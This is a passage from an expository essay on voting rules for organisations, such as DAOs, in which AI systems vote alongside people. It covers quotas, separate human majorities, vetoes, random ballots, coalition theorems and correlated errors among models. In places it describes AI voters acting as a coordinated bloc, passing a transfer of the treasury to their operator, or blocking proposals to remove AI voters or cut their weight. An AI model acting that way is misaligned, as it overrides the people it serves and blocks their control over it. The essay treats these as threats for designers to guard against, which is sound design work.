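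Shahaf and colleagues prove that the genuine voters can still change the status quo only if σ is strictly below one third, whereas the conditions above allow τ to equal one third. The ceilings differ because the rules treat ties differently. Their rule passes a proposal only if a majority of the genuine voters want it, so an even split among them preserves the status quo. The condition $q \ge (1+\tau)/2$ protects only an actual human majority, so AI voters can break a tie among the humans.

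Meir and colleagues show that no voting rule can exceed this ceiling without a way to distinguish fake voters from genuine ones. Suppose 34 of 100 voters are fake. If the 66 genuine voters can pass a proposal that all the fakes oppose, the rule must pass proposals by 66 votes to 34. But the same count could arise if 34 of the 66 supporters were fake and all 34 opponents were genuine. The genuine voters would then oppose the proposal by 34 to 32, and the rule would still pass it.

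Both the AI guarantees and this result assume that everyone votes. Meir and colleagues show that the ceiling drops further when genuine voters abstain. Fake voters are hidden, so Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ by checking a random sample of accounts and adding a safety margin. But AI voters may be openly registered, in which case the organisation sets τ itself. An organisation that admits AI voters also presumably wants their votes to count, whereas fake voters have no right to any say.

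The approach extends to votes on a number, such as a membership fee. Suppose the fee is 5 tokens, most of the 80 people want a somewhat higher one, and the 20 AI systems all ask for 1,000. The median of all 100 votes would be at or above what 50 of the 80 people want. The rule of Shahaf and colleagues discards the highest 20 votes before taking the median, which here leaves the median of the people's votes. If the recalculated median were no longer above 5, the fee would stay the same. The rule is both safe and live within the same limit of one third.

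### A separate human majority

If the organisation knows which votes come from AI systems, it can count the human votes separately and require a majority of them as well as a majority of all votes. In the assembly of 100, a proposal would then need 51 votes overall, and 41 of the 80 people would have to support it. If 45 people are in favour, the AI bloc can still stop the proposal by opposing it, but it can't pass a proposal that only 39 people support, because every proposal needs a majority of the human votes.

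The separate count also raises the maximum share of the weight that AI voters can hold. Because the separate count alone prevents imposition, the overall quota can stay at a simple majority. A unanimous human electorate can then pass a proposal as long as AI voters hold less than half of the weight.

The table compares several rules in the assembly. Its last two columns give the probability that the AI bloc decides the outcome, first if the 80 people vote by flipping fair coins and then if every number of supporters is equally likely, as in the earlier comparison.

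| Rule | People needed if the AI bloc is in favour | If it is against | Bloc decides: coin flips | Bloc decides: shared swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 31 | 51 | 97% | 25% |
| 60 votes | 40 | 60 | 54% | 25% |
| 67 votes | 47 | 67 | 7% | 25% |
| 51 votes, including 41 people | 41 | 51 | 45% | 12% |
| The same, but 48 people are always enough | 41 | 48 | 41% | 9% |

Under coin flips, a two-thirds quota appears to remove nearly all of the bloc's influence, but only because 80 coin flips rarely produce the 47 supporters that a proposal would need even with the bloc's help. If opinion swings more widely, as it does in real elections, the higher quota doesn't change how often the bloc decides the outcome. The separate majority halves how often the bloc decides, and lets people overcome the bloc with 51 supporters instead of 60 or 67. If reliable labels exist, it is probably better than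 a high quota. The last rule in the table goes further by letting a human majority of 60% pass any proposal, so AI votes matter only when people are closely divided.

High quotas and separate majorities both favour the status quo. In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2017) defend treating the status quo as a special option, because a vote always starts from an existing state of affairs and people should always be able to keep it. They warn that whoever sets up a vote can, in effect, veto the status quo by listing only changes. Adding "no change" to the list may not be enough. In an example they take from earlier work, nine voters choose among three proposals and the status quo. The leading proposal has four first choices and the status quo has none, yet five of the nine prefer the status quo to that proposal. A final vote between the winner and "no change" would protect those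 five, which is a sensible precaution if an AI system draws up the list.

But the status quo can be harmful. An operator whose agents profit from the current fee schedule only needs to block reforms, and requiring a separate human majority does not prevent that. AI voters could also block proposals to lower τ or remove an AI voter. A designer can avoid this by letting only humans vote on decisions about AI voters, or by having AI voting rights expire unless a human majority renews them.

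### A human veto

If everyone votes, a veto held by a majority of the people works almost like requiring a separate human majority. In the assembly, 41 people could stop any proposal. The two rules differ when some people don't vote, because a separate majority requires people to vote for a proposal, while a veto requires them to vote against it.

Giving the veto to one person, such as the chair of a board, is a simpler guarantee, because nothing can pass without that person's consent. But it creates a dominant party. If the others vote by coin flip, the person with the veto is decisive about half the time, like the AI system that screened proposals in the earlier example. The rule then limits the AI voters but no longer limits every party's influence.

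*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes tests of several voting rules for parties that share a decision model and have to agree on changes to it. When two of three votes were enough, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two parties it did not affect. Requiring every party to agree gave each one a veto, which protects its holder's judgement whether or not that judgement is right. When the data contained errors, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases under this rule. The parties in these tests were not people facing AI systems, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often human vetoes would be mistaken.

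One of the tested rules let a veto stand only if an independent tester measured the disputed cases again. This resolved the conflicts and required the parties to disclose between 1 and 13 records. An organisation could do something similar by requiring a reason for each veto and a review by someone outside the dispute. How a party uses its veto also depends on what it can see. In another test, a party gave a false value for its own data and no other party's veto stopped it, because even with the false value the others were better off than with no change.

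Powerful parties may insist on a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states might jointly approve updates to rules built into AI chips. If a supermajority could approve an update, other states might collude against a major state that lacked the votes to block it, for example by slowing down the chips or models it mainly uses. Major states would therefore have reason to negotiate an effective veto. But the power to overrule a single state may be desirable because it counters the concentration of power. Large token holders in a DAO could also demand a veto in response to a party cap, and the designer would face the same trade-off.

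### Drawing a ballot at random

The random ballot described earlier also works with unequal weights, if each ballot's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. Each party's influence then equals its share of the weight. A bloc's influence is the sum of its members' influence, so voters gain nothing by forming one. The random ballot is therefore the only design here under which the condition of Xia and colleagues limits influence as well as weight.

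Chance can also remove the reason to vote insincerely. A ballot has no effect unless the rule draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome, so voters do best to name the option they like most. An ordinary majority vote between two options has the same advantage. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that if nobody can ever gain by misstating their preferences under a rule, that rule is a lottery over simpler rules. Each simpler rule either lets only one voter affect the outcome or restricts the outcome to two fixed options.

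*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) states that the random ballot is the only rule that resists manipulation in this way, treats voters equally and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another. This holds only if no voter is indifferent between options. Brandl shows that no extension of the random ballot to indifferent voters keeps both its efficiency and its resistance to manipulation. AI delegates with short instructions may well be indifferent on many questions, so the uniqueness result may not cover them.

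The drawback is that an unpopular option sometimes wins, as in the earlier example. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) notes that the random ballot fails the "absolute winner property", which requires a rule to choose any option that more than half of the voters rank first. Repeated votes on the same proposal make an unpopular result more likely. Suppose only the 20 AI systems support a proposal to transfer the treasury to their operator. If the operator can submit it ten times, the probability that it passes at least once rises from 20% to 89%.

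Drawing three ballots and following the majority would reduce the 20% to about 10%. A proposal that 99% of voters support would fail about once in 3,000 votes instead of once in 100. But influence would no longer equal weight, because a voter's effect would again depend on how the others vote.

Another weakness is that a compromise can never win if it is everyone's second choice. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes a method called MaxParC that keeps power proportional but rewards agreement. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 means "I approve of this option if fewer than 10% of voters do not." The method then draws one ballot and, from the options that voter approves of, chooses the one with the most approval overall.

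Suppose the 80 people in the assembly favour one plan, the 20 AI systems favour another, and everyone likes a third plan almost as much as their favourite. If all 100 voters rate the third plan 10, they all approve of it and it is certain to win. If the AI bloc refuses, 20% of the voters withhold approval, so the people's conditional approval lapses too. The people's favourite then has an 80% chance of winning and the bloc's has a 20% chance. The bloc is worse off than if it had agreed, and it can't get more than its share.

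Heitzig and Simmons compared the methods in simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions. On a scale from 0% (voters get their least preferred option) to 100% (they get their favourite), average satisfaction was about 67% under most majority methods, 61% under MaxParC and 57% under a random ballot. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the results of the majority methods. The simulated voters included sincere and strategic ones but no separate group of AI systems, so the figures indicate how much satisfaction is lost by using chance in general, but not how much would be lost in a mixed electorate.

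To offset that drawback, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) argue in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that such methods give minorities an equal share of power without favouring the status quo, which neither a high quota nor a separate human majority can do. The fairness comes from averaging over many decisions. A DAO that awards 200 small grants a year could reasonably let chance give AI voters their 20%, but not when a single decision could lose its whole treasury, because later decisions could not make up for that loss.

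## How small a coordinated group can decide the vote

A group much smaller than a 20% or even 10% cap allows can sometimes decide most outcomes. How small the group can be depends on the voting rule and, even more, on how everyone else votes.

### A bloc under majority rule

Suppose 100 people vote alongside a bloc of 20 AI votes, and a proposal needs 61 of the 120 votes. The bloc decides the outcome whenever between 41 and 60 people are in favour, because the proposal then passes only if the bloc supports it.

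If each person votes yes with probability 0.5, the number of human supporters falls in that range 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the average number of supporters is 60, at the edge of the range, and the bloc decides the result 54% of the time. At 0.7, the bloc decides the result only 2% of the time, though it still has a sixth of the votes.

The first of these figures follows from a general formula. Suppose $n$ other voters flip fair coins. Each adds 1/4 to the variance of the number of yes votes, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}/2$. A bloc of $b$ votes decides the outcome when the number of yes votes among the others is within about $b/2$ of an even split, which is $b/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. For large $n$ this gives

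$$P(\text{bloc decides}) \approx P\left(|Z| < \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A bloc of $\sqrt{n}$ votes decides about 68% of outcomes and a bloc of $2\sqrt{n}$ votes about 95%. For 100 other voters, $2\sqrt{n}$ is 20 votes. For a million it is 2,000, or 0.2% of the electorate.

This result fails if the other voters lean even slightly to one side. If each of a million voters says yes with probability 0.51, yes wins by about 20,000 votes, give or take about 1,000, and a bloc of 2,000 almost never changes the outcome. A bloc needs a fixed share of the votes to overturn a lean of a fixed size, however large the electorate is.

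A small bloc is also less likely to decide a large vote when all voters share the same swings in opinion. If every number of yes votes from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, a bloc of $b$ votes decides the outcome with probability $b/(n+1)$. The 20 AI votes then decide about 20% of outcomes, and a bloc of 2,000 among a million decides 0.2%. The election data of Gelman and colleagues are closer to this case than to coin flips. The $\sqrt{n}$ figure therefore applies to evenly divided, independent voters and poorly predicts most large votes.

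### Rules that resist larger coalitions

In 1985, the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial asked whether another rule could resist larger groups than majority rule does. They studied a group of computers that must agree on a random bit. Each computer broadcasts a coin flip, and a fixed rule turns the flips into one result. In *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015), Meka describes the threat as a coalition of dishonest computers that broadcast last, after seeing all the other flips. In voting terms, the honest computers are independent voters who are equally likely to vote either way, and a rule resists a coalition if the honest votes usually settle the outcome regardless of how the coalition votes.

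Ben-Or and Linial found a rule for $n$ voters that resists coalitions of up to order $n^{0.63}$, compared with $n^{0.5}$ for majority rule. It puts the voters into groups of three, takes the majority in each group, then groups those results in threes and repeats until one result is left. With 59,049 voters there are ten levels. At each level, a change matters only if the other two results in the group differ, which happens half the time, so a single voter is decisive with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A coalition of $q$ voters can decide the outcome with probability at most $q/1{,}024$. A bloc of 486 voters, which would decide 95% of simple majority votes, decides at most 47% under this rule.

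The drawback of this protection is that 1,024 well-placed voters can pass a proposal that the other 58,025 oppose, by winning two results out of three at every level.

In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nati Linial proved that every yes-or-no voting rule with $n$ voters has some voter who is decisive with probability at least of order $(\log n)/n$, provided that a proposal passes about half the time when everyone flips a coin. If that voter joins a coalition and always votes yes, the proposal's chance of passing rises by half that probability. The coalition can then keep recruiting whichever remaining voter is most likely to be decisive. Each recruit adds at least order $(\log n)/n$ to the chance of passing until passage is nearly certain, so about $n/\log n$ recruits are enough. The same procedure works for blocking a proposal.

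The theorem is usually stated for a coalition of size $O(n/\log n)$, meaning at most a constant times $n/\log n$. As a share of the electorate, this is at most a constant divided by $\log n$, which shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Under these assumptions, no yes-or-no rule can resist every coalition with 10% of the votes, or any other fixed percentage, once the electorate is large enough.

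The "tribes" rule, also due to Ben-Or and Linial, shows why limiting each voter's influence is not enough to stop a small group from deciding the vote. Suppose 110 voters form 22 groups of five, and a proposal passes if at least one group is unanimously in favour. If every voter flips a coin, the proposal passes about half the time, and a single voter is decisive with probability 0.032, compared with 0.076 under majority rule. But an operator whose AI systems hold all five votes in one group can pass any proposal. Blocking every proposal takes 22 votes, one in each group. For a large electorate of $n$ voters, *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) gives the corresponding sizes as about $\log n$ voters to pass a proposal and about $n/\log n$ to block one.

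Miklós Ajtai and Linial turned this idea into a much stronger rule in 1993. The rule divides the same voters into groups in many different ways, and a proposal passes only if every division contains at least one unanimous group. A coalition that fills a whole group in one division is scattered in the others, so it cannot supply a unanimous group in every division. To block a proposal, it would have to break up every unanimous group in at least one division, and with the right group size there are usually several. The rule resists coalitions of order $n/(\log n)^2$.

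Ajtai and Linial proved that suitable divisions exist but gave no efficient way to find them. Meka supplied one. In Meka's version, unlike in the original, an additional yes vote can never defeat a proposal. This is surely a minimum requirement for a real vote.

The table compares how these sizes grow, using base-2 logarithms and setting all the unknown constants to 1, so its entries are not actual thresholds.

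| Formula | 1,000 voters | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule: $\sqrt{n}$ | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Repeated majority of three: $n^{0.63}$ | 78 | 6,100 | 480,000 |
| Ajtai and Linial's rule: $n/(\log n)^2$ | 10 | 2,500 | 1.1 million |
| Limit for any yes-or-no rule: $n/\log n$ | 100 | 50,000 | 33 million |

The rule that is strongest in theory has no clear advantage at the size of most organisations. It would also be hard to defend to members, because even in the simple tribes example, five supporters can defeat 105 opponents and 88 supporters can lose to 22. Majority rule with a cap on each party's votes is probably still the better choice for a board or a DAO.

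### Ballots with more than two options

Voters might instead give a score from 0 to 100 or rank several plans, even though the final decision is still whether a proposal passes. These more detailed ballots might seem to allow a rule that coalitions cannot defeat.

A 1992 paper by Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the result about a single influential voter to such ballots. It also stated that small coalitions could again force either outcome, but Ehud Friedgut discovered that this was false. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls that an example in the 1992 paper itself disproved it.

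In a version of that example with 100 voters, each picks a whole number from 0 to 99 at random, and the proposal passes only if nobody picks 0, which happens 37% of the time. Any one voter can block it by picking 0, but ten voters who want it to pass can only avoid 0 themselves, which raises the chance to 40%. Friedgut therefore published a conjecture in 2004 that some small coalition can always force at least one of the two outcomes.

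Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (September 2026) that in any vote with n voters and two possible outcomes, some coalition of $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ voters can force one of the two outcomes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, however many options each ballot has. The failure probability ε can be any small fixed number, and the constant in the bound depends on ε but not on the number of options.

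The proof first reduces the problem to rules in which the options run from low to high and a higher ballot never hurts the proposal. It then builds a coalition to block the proposal:

1. Look for a voter whose lowest ballot would reduce the chance of passage by at least $\delta = c\sqrt{\log n}/n$, where $c$ is a small constant. Add that voter to the coalition, fix the ballot at its lowest value and repeat.
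2. Each step lowers the chance of passage by at least δ, so there can be at most $1/\delta$ steps, which is of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. If the chance falls to ε, the coalition can block the proposal and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise the search stops because no remaining voter can do much to block the proposal. All the remaining voters' separate effects towards blocking then add up to at most $c\sqrt{\log n}$. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani show that, in this situation, a different coalition of at most $\sqrt{n}$ voters can force the proposal through.

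The third step, which is the hard one, translates each ballot into many yes-or-no bits that are rarely yes, then applies a theorem Hamed Hatami proved in 2012 about rules with little total influence. The voters whose ballots the first step fixed can then vote freely, because those ballots were already as unfavourable as possible.

Friedgut improved the bound to $O(n/(\varepsilon\log n))$ within weeks, with a shorter proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra produced after two suggestions about which tools to use. The proof replaces a small random fraction ρ of the ballots with extreme ones and gradually shifts these from lowest to highest. The chance of passage can rise by at most 1 during the shift, so at some point it must rise slowly. At that point the voters have little total influence, and a small group can force one outcome. The group can force the same outcome in the original vote if roughly a fraction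 ρ of the other voters join it and deliberately cast the extreme ballots.

For a fixed ε, the limit for rich ballots is now of the same order as the limit for yes-or-no ballots, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by replacing a yes-or-no ballot with scores or rankings. It is still unknown whether any rule can reach this limit, because the best known rules resist only coalitions of order $n/(\log n)^2$.

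### From the theorems to real electorates

These theorems are about abstract voters, so they apply equally to people and AI systems that meet the assumptions. The most important assumption is that everyone outside the coalition votes independently.

The conclusion of Kahn, Kalai and Linial can fail when votes are not independent. If the majority decides, and shared swings in opinion make every number of yes votes among the $n$ other voters equally likely, a coalition of $b$ voters in favour can pass a proposal with probability of about $(n+b)/(2n)$. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs $0.9n$ votes, or 47% of the total. In a large electorate, a coalition of order $n/\log n$ is much smaller than that.

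Voters' leans toward yes or no are less of a problem for the mathematics, but they can make the result trivial. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani cite a 2019 theorem that, for independent yes-or-no voters with any leans, a coalition of order $n\log\log n/\log n$ can force some outcome. That outcome may be the one that would have happened anyway. If each of 10,000 voters says yes with probability 0.6, nearly every proposal passes under majority rule even with no coalition. *Resilient functions* (2024) extends Ajtai and Linial's construction of a coalition-resistant rule to voters with leans, although the largest coalition the rule can resist is then somewhat smaller.

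The coalition in these theorems also sees all the other votes before it chooses its own, which is realistic where votes on a blockchain are public as they arrive. But seeing the votes doesn't help a coalition with a fixed aim under any rule in which an extra yes vote never hurts a proposal, because its best plan is always to vote yes to pass the proposal or no to block it. Secret ballots would therefore not stop such a coalition under majority rule.

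The theorems guarantee only that some coalition of the stated size can decide the vote. Under majority rule, all coalitions of the same size are equally strong, but under the tribes rule, five voters in the same group can decide a vote that five voters spread across different groups cannot. A designer who uses groups should assign voters to them at random rather than let operators choose.

Friedgut's proof is also limited by the size of the electorate. It contains a constant that is at least 1, so for a coalition that succeeds 90% of the time, it cannot guarantee a coalition smaller than the whole electorate unless there are at least $e^{20}$ voters, about 485 million. The designer of a DAO with 5,000 members therefore has to calculate the bloc's chances under the actual rule.

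These results all concern a single round of voting. According to *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025), procedures with several rounds can withstand a coalition with a fixed share of the players. The best ones need about $\log^* n$ rounds, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less, which is five for a million players. No number of rounds is enough against a coalition of half the players.

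These procedures choose a random bit or a random leader without counting anyone's preferences, so they cannot replace a majority vote. They could help with the random-ballot rule, which needs a draw that no party can rig.

### AI voters that vote alike without an agreement

The coalitions described so far coordinate deliberately, and one operator controlling 20 accounts would have the same effect. AI voters with different operators might also vote like a bloc without ever communicating, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

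*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between two models' errors, across all pairs of models, was 0.391, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors.

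The effective number of voters expresses such a correlation as a number of independent voters. For $k$ voters with a mean pairwise correlation ρ, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each voter's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ correlated errors has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$. The average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and setting the two equal gives $m = k_{\text{eff}}$. For Kohli's panel, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18. With the same correlation, 200 agents would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent voters, and adding more agents could never raise that above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

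The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using one model from each family did not help, since the effective number of independent voters fell to 1.93. A rule that AI voters must come from different developers would therefore be a weak safeguard against shared errors.

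Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.70, compared with 0.40 for agents running on different models. The effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the market grew from 5 agents to 40.

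Begin and colleagues traced much of this to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other models rated higher. After this training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Instructions can make copies of a model more independent, but most of the correlation remained with these roles.

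People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The table applies the formula to larger groups.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | 10 voters | 200 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Nine different models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
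| Human annotators (Kohli) | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 | 6 to 12 |

Some of this correlation may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which the human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the 0.391. Questions that are hard for models but easy for people could still explain some of the rest.

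The effective number measures how much information a group of votes contains, not how much power the group has. Correlated votes cancel each other less than independent votes do, so they shift the total further, and a group's power can rise as its effective number falls. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models correlated voting by having each voter copy a common opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise decide alone. If the leader and the voters are equally likely to be right, the correlation between voters is $\pi^2$, so a correlation of 0.391 means that each voter copies the leader about 63% of the time.

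In this model, 12 or 13 of the 20 AI voters copy the leader in a typical vote. If the remaining AI voters and all 100 people flip fair coins, the leader's choice decides the outcome about three quarters of the time, compared with 95% if all 20 AI voters act as a bloc. But the "leader" may only be a habit that the AI models picked up in training, in which case nobody is using this power. Someone gains the power if they can steer the habit, for example a developer who updates a widely used model or a proposer who finds wording that most models approve of.

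All this assumes that AI systems' votes are as correlated as their errors, which may be false. The correlation is between models' errors on labelling tasks, but many votes have no correct answer, and AI delegates may be following instructions from members who want different things. Labelling errors are probably a better guide to votes on factual matters, such as whether a software change is safe, than to votes on how to divide a budget.

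The most direct evidence on ballots comes from Switzerland. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a political questionnaire and then asked nine of them to vote on 48 real federal referendums. On the questionnaire, the leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more closely (92.3%) than politicians within a single party did (88.6%). On the referendums, the eight models that gave usable answers differed widely. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 6% of the proposals and Llama 4 Maverick on 65%, so the two must have disagreed on more than half. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. (The ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 98% of the time when it saw only a short German summary.)

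Some of the models still voted almost identically. Two matched the actual results on 47 and 46 of the 48 referendums, so they agreed with each other on at least 45. Some of these matches may come from results in the training data, although Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release. Mistral Large, however, gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the referendums, so two delegates running on the same model could vote differently because their members speak different languages.

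An older experiment found voting closer to a bloc. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tested models on 47 proposals from the Parliament and reports that Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B, when they had no assigned identity, each supported all but four, so they must have agreed on at least 39. Such agreement can occur without any correlation, because two voters who each say yes to 90% of proposals at random will agree 82% of the time. For a designer, approving nearly everything is a problem even without correlation, because the AI votes then lower the human support that almost any proposal needs.

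Agreement among AI voters is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good. When all nine models in Kohli's experiment agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, should split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases. Far fewer splits can be a sign of dependence, unless easy questions or unequal accuracy explain the shortfall.

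Neither the labelling tests nor the referendum test used delegates instructed by real members. Until an organisation has its own voting records, it would be prudent to calculate influence by treating AI voters that run on the same model as one bloc, then to repeat the calculation with all AI voters in one bloc as the worst case. That calculation shows what the AI voters could decide together, but whether they would gain by doing so depends on the equilibrium.

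## Stable outcomes when no single voter is decisive

Suppose five voters all prefer option A to option B, yet all five vote for B. If one of them switches to A, B still wins by four votes to one. Nobody can gain by switching alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even though everyone would rather have A. Of the 32 ways the five can vote, 22 are equilibria, and B wins in six of those.

Under plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) note in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that with three or more voters, each option wins in some equilibrium, however many options there are and whatever the voters prefer. For this reason, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, call the basic notion of Nash equilibrium "effectively useless" for voting.

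This partly answers the open problem of Xia and colleagues, who ask when a DAO with human and AI voters has a stable equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on who the voters are, so if they all know what they want, such a vote usually has many equilibria. Private information about which option is better raises separate problems. The difficulty is predicting which equilibrium the voters will reach and steering them away from the bad ones.

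### What a limit on influence guarantees

Let each voter value the outcomes on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and suppose that changing one vote moves at most ε of probability from some outcomes to others. If $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the probabilities of outcome $j$ before and after the change, and $u_j$ is its value to the voter, the voter's gain is

$$\sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,u_j \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

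If a rule lets each voter shift at most ε of probability between outcomes, a voter gains the most by moving all of it from an outcome worth 0 to one worth 1, a gain of ε. Every possible combination of ballots is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter can gain more than ε by changing their ballot alone.

The random ballot shows how little this guarantees. With 100 equal votes, ε is 0.01. If all 100 voters prefer A but vote for B, B wins for certain, and each voter could gain only 0.01 by switching. The worst possible outcome is therefore an approximate equilibrium. It is not an exact one, because each voter would still gain slightly by voting for A.

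Majority rule limits each voter's influence only on average. In a close vote, one changed ballot can move the probability of passing from 0 to 1, so a voter who foresees a tie can gain the full value of changing the outcome. A voter who knows only that the chance of being decisive is 0.01 can expect to gain at most 1% of that value.

Voters may care about the ballot they cast, not only the result. Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence*, give the example of a staunch Democrat who finds it distasteful to vote for a Republican even when the vote changes nothing. Because this distaste can be large, not every combination of ballots is an approximate equilibrium. They prove that one still exists and that a program can find it quickly. For each possible vote total, the program works out each voter's best ballot, then checks whether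 those ballots roughly reproduce the total. The error, meaning the most any voter could gain by switching ballots, is at most of the order of one voter's largest effect on the total multiplied by how steeply payoffs change with the total.

With $n$ equal votes, one voter's effect is $1/n$, so the error shrinks as the electorate grows. But the theorem requires payoffs that change gradually, as they do when a vote divides a budget in proportion to support. When a proposal either passes or fails, the payoff jumps at the quota, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

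### Ruling out bad equilibria

Game theorists narrow down the equilibria with added conditions called refinements. The simplest is to remove weakly dominated ballots. A ballot is weakly dominated if some other ballot is never worse for the voter and is sometimes better. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less never helps you, and it hurts you when your vote is decisive. Removing such votes leaves only sincere ballots, so A wins five votes to none.

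A voter choosing between A and B can safely vote for the one they prefer without knowing anything about the other voters. This works for a person, an AI delegate or an operator who casts 20 votes at once, because extra votes for A never hurt A. It fails if the voter wants something besides the better outcome. For example, an AI agent whose operator rewards it for being on the winning side may do best by voting for B if everyone else does.

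Excluding weakly dominated votes rules out much less when there are three options. Suppose all five voters rank A first, B second and C last. Under plurality rule, a vote for C is weakly dominated, but a vote for B is not, because it would be the right choice if the others were split between B and C. All five voting for B is therefore still a stable outcome. A second round of elimination would rule out B, since a vote for B has no use once nobody votes for C, but each voter would have to be confident that the others had already ruled out C. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein object that such models assume unlimited steps of reasoning and full knowledge of everyone's preferences. An AI voter may manage the steps better than a person, but in a mixed electorate it also has to predict whether the people will follow them.

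Elkind and colleagues study a different condition, in which voters slightly prefer to vote honestly when their vote cannot change the result. In the five-voter example, each voter then switches to A, because lying achieves nothing. An operator can write this preference into an AI voter's instructions, while among people it depends on conscience. If voters slightly prefer to abstain instead, exactly one of them votes in every equilibrium with a single leading option.

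Honest voting doesn't always lead to a good outcome. In an example adapted from Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 45 of 100 voters favour a, 40 favour b and 15 favour c, and ties go to a. The supporters of c all prefer b to a, so a majority of 55 voters prefers b to a. But if everyone votes honestly, a wins, and no single voter can change that. If six supporters of c voted for b instead, b would win by 46 votes to 45.

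A strong equilibrium rules out such outcomes by requiring that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. A k-strong equilibrium requires this only for groups of at most k voters. Honest voting in the example is a 5-strong equilibrium but not a 6-strong one. But if one operator controls all 15 votes for c, honest voting is not even a Nash equilibrium among the parties.

To switch their votes together, people have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep to it, which is difficult when ballots are secret. AI agents with a common operator need none of this, and agents with different owners might exchange messages or bind themselves through code on a blockchain. Designers face a tension because the coordination that lets voters escape a bad equilibrium also lets them form a bloc. If all 100 voters prefer A but vote for B, at least 51 must switch to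 elect A. A rule that kept all coalitions below 51 members would leave them stuck with B.

Some votes have no strong equilibrium. For example, three voters might rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If A wins, the last two voters both prefer C and can elect it together. If C wins, two voters prefer B, and if B wins, two prefer A. Coordination then produces a cycle, whether the voters are people or AI systems.

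A designer can change the payoffs instead of relying on voters to coordinate. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models the governance of deployed AI agents as a contest in which backers and objectors commit resources. Authorisation requires the backing to reach a fixed minimum and to exceed the objections by a set margin. Thresholds like these allow an equilibrium in which everybody abstains because nobody else contributes. The mechanism adds a refund bonus, which makes holding back and letting the proposal fail a weakly dominated choice. This requires less of voters than a strong equilibrium does, but somebody has to fund the bonus.

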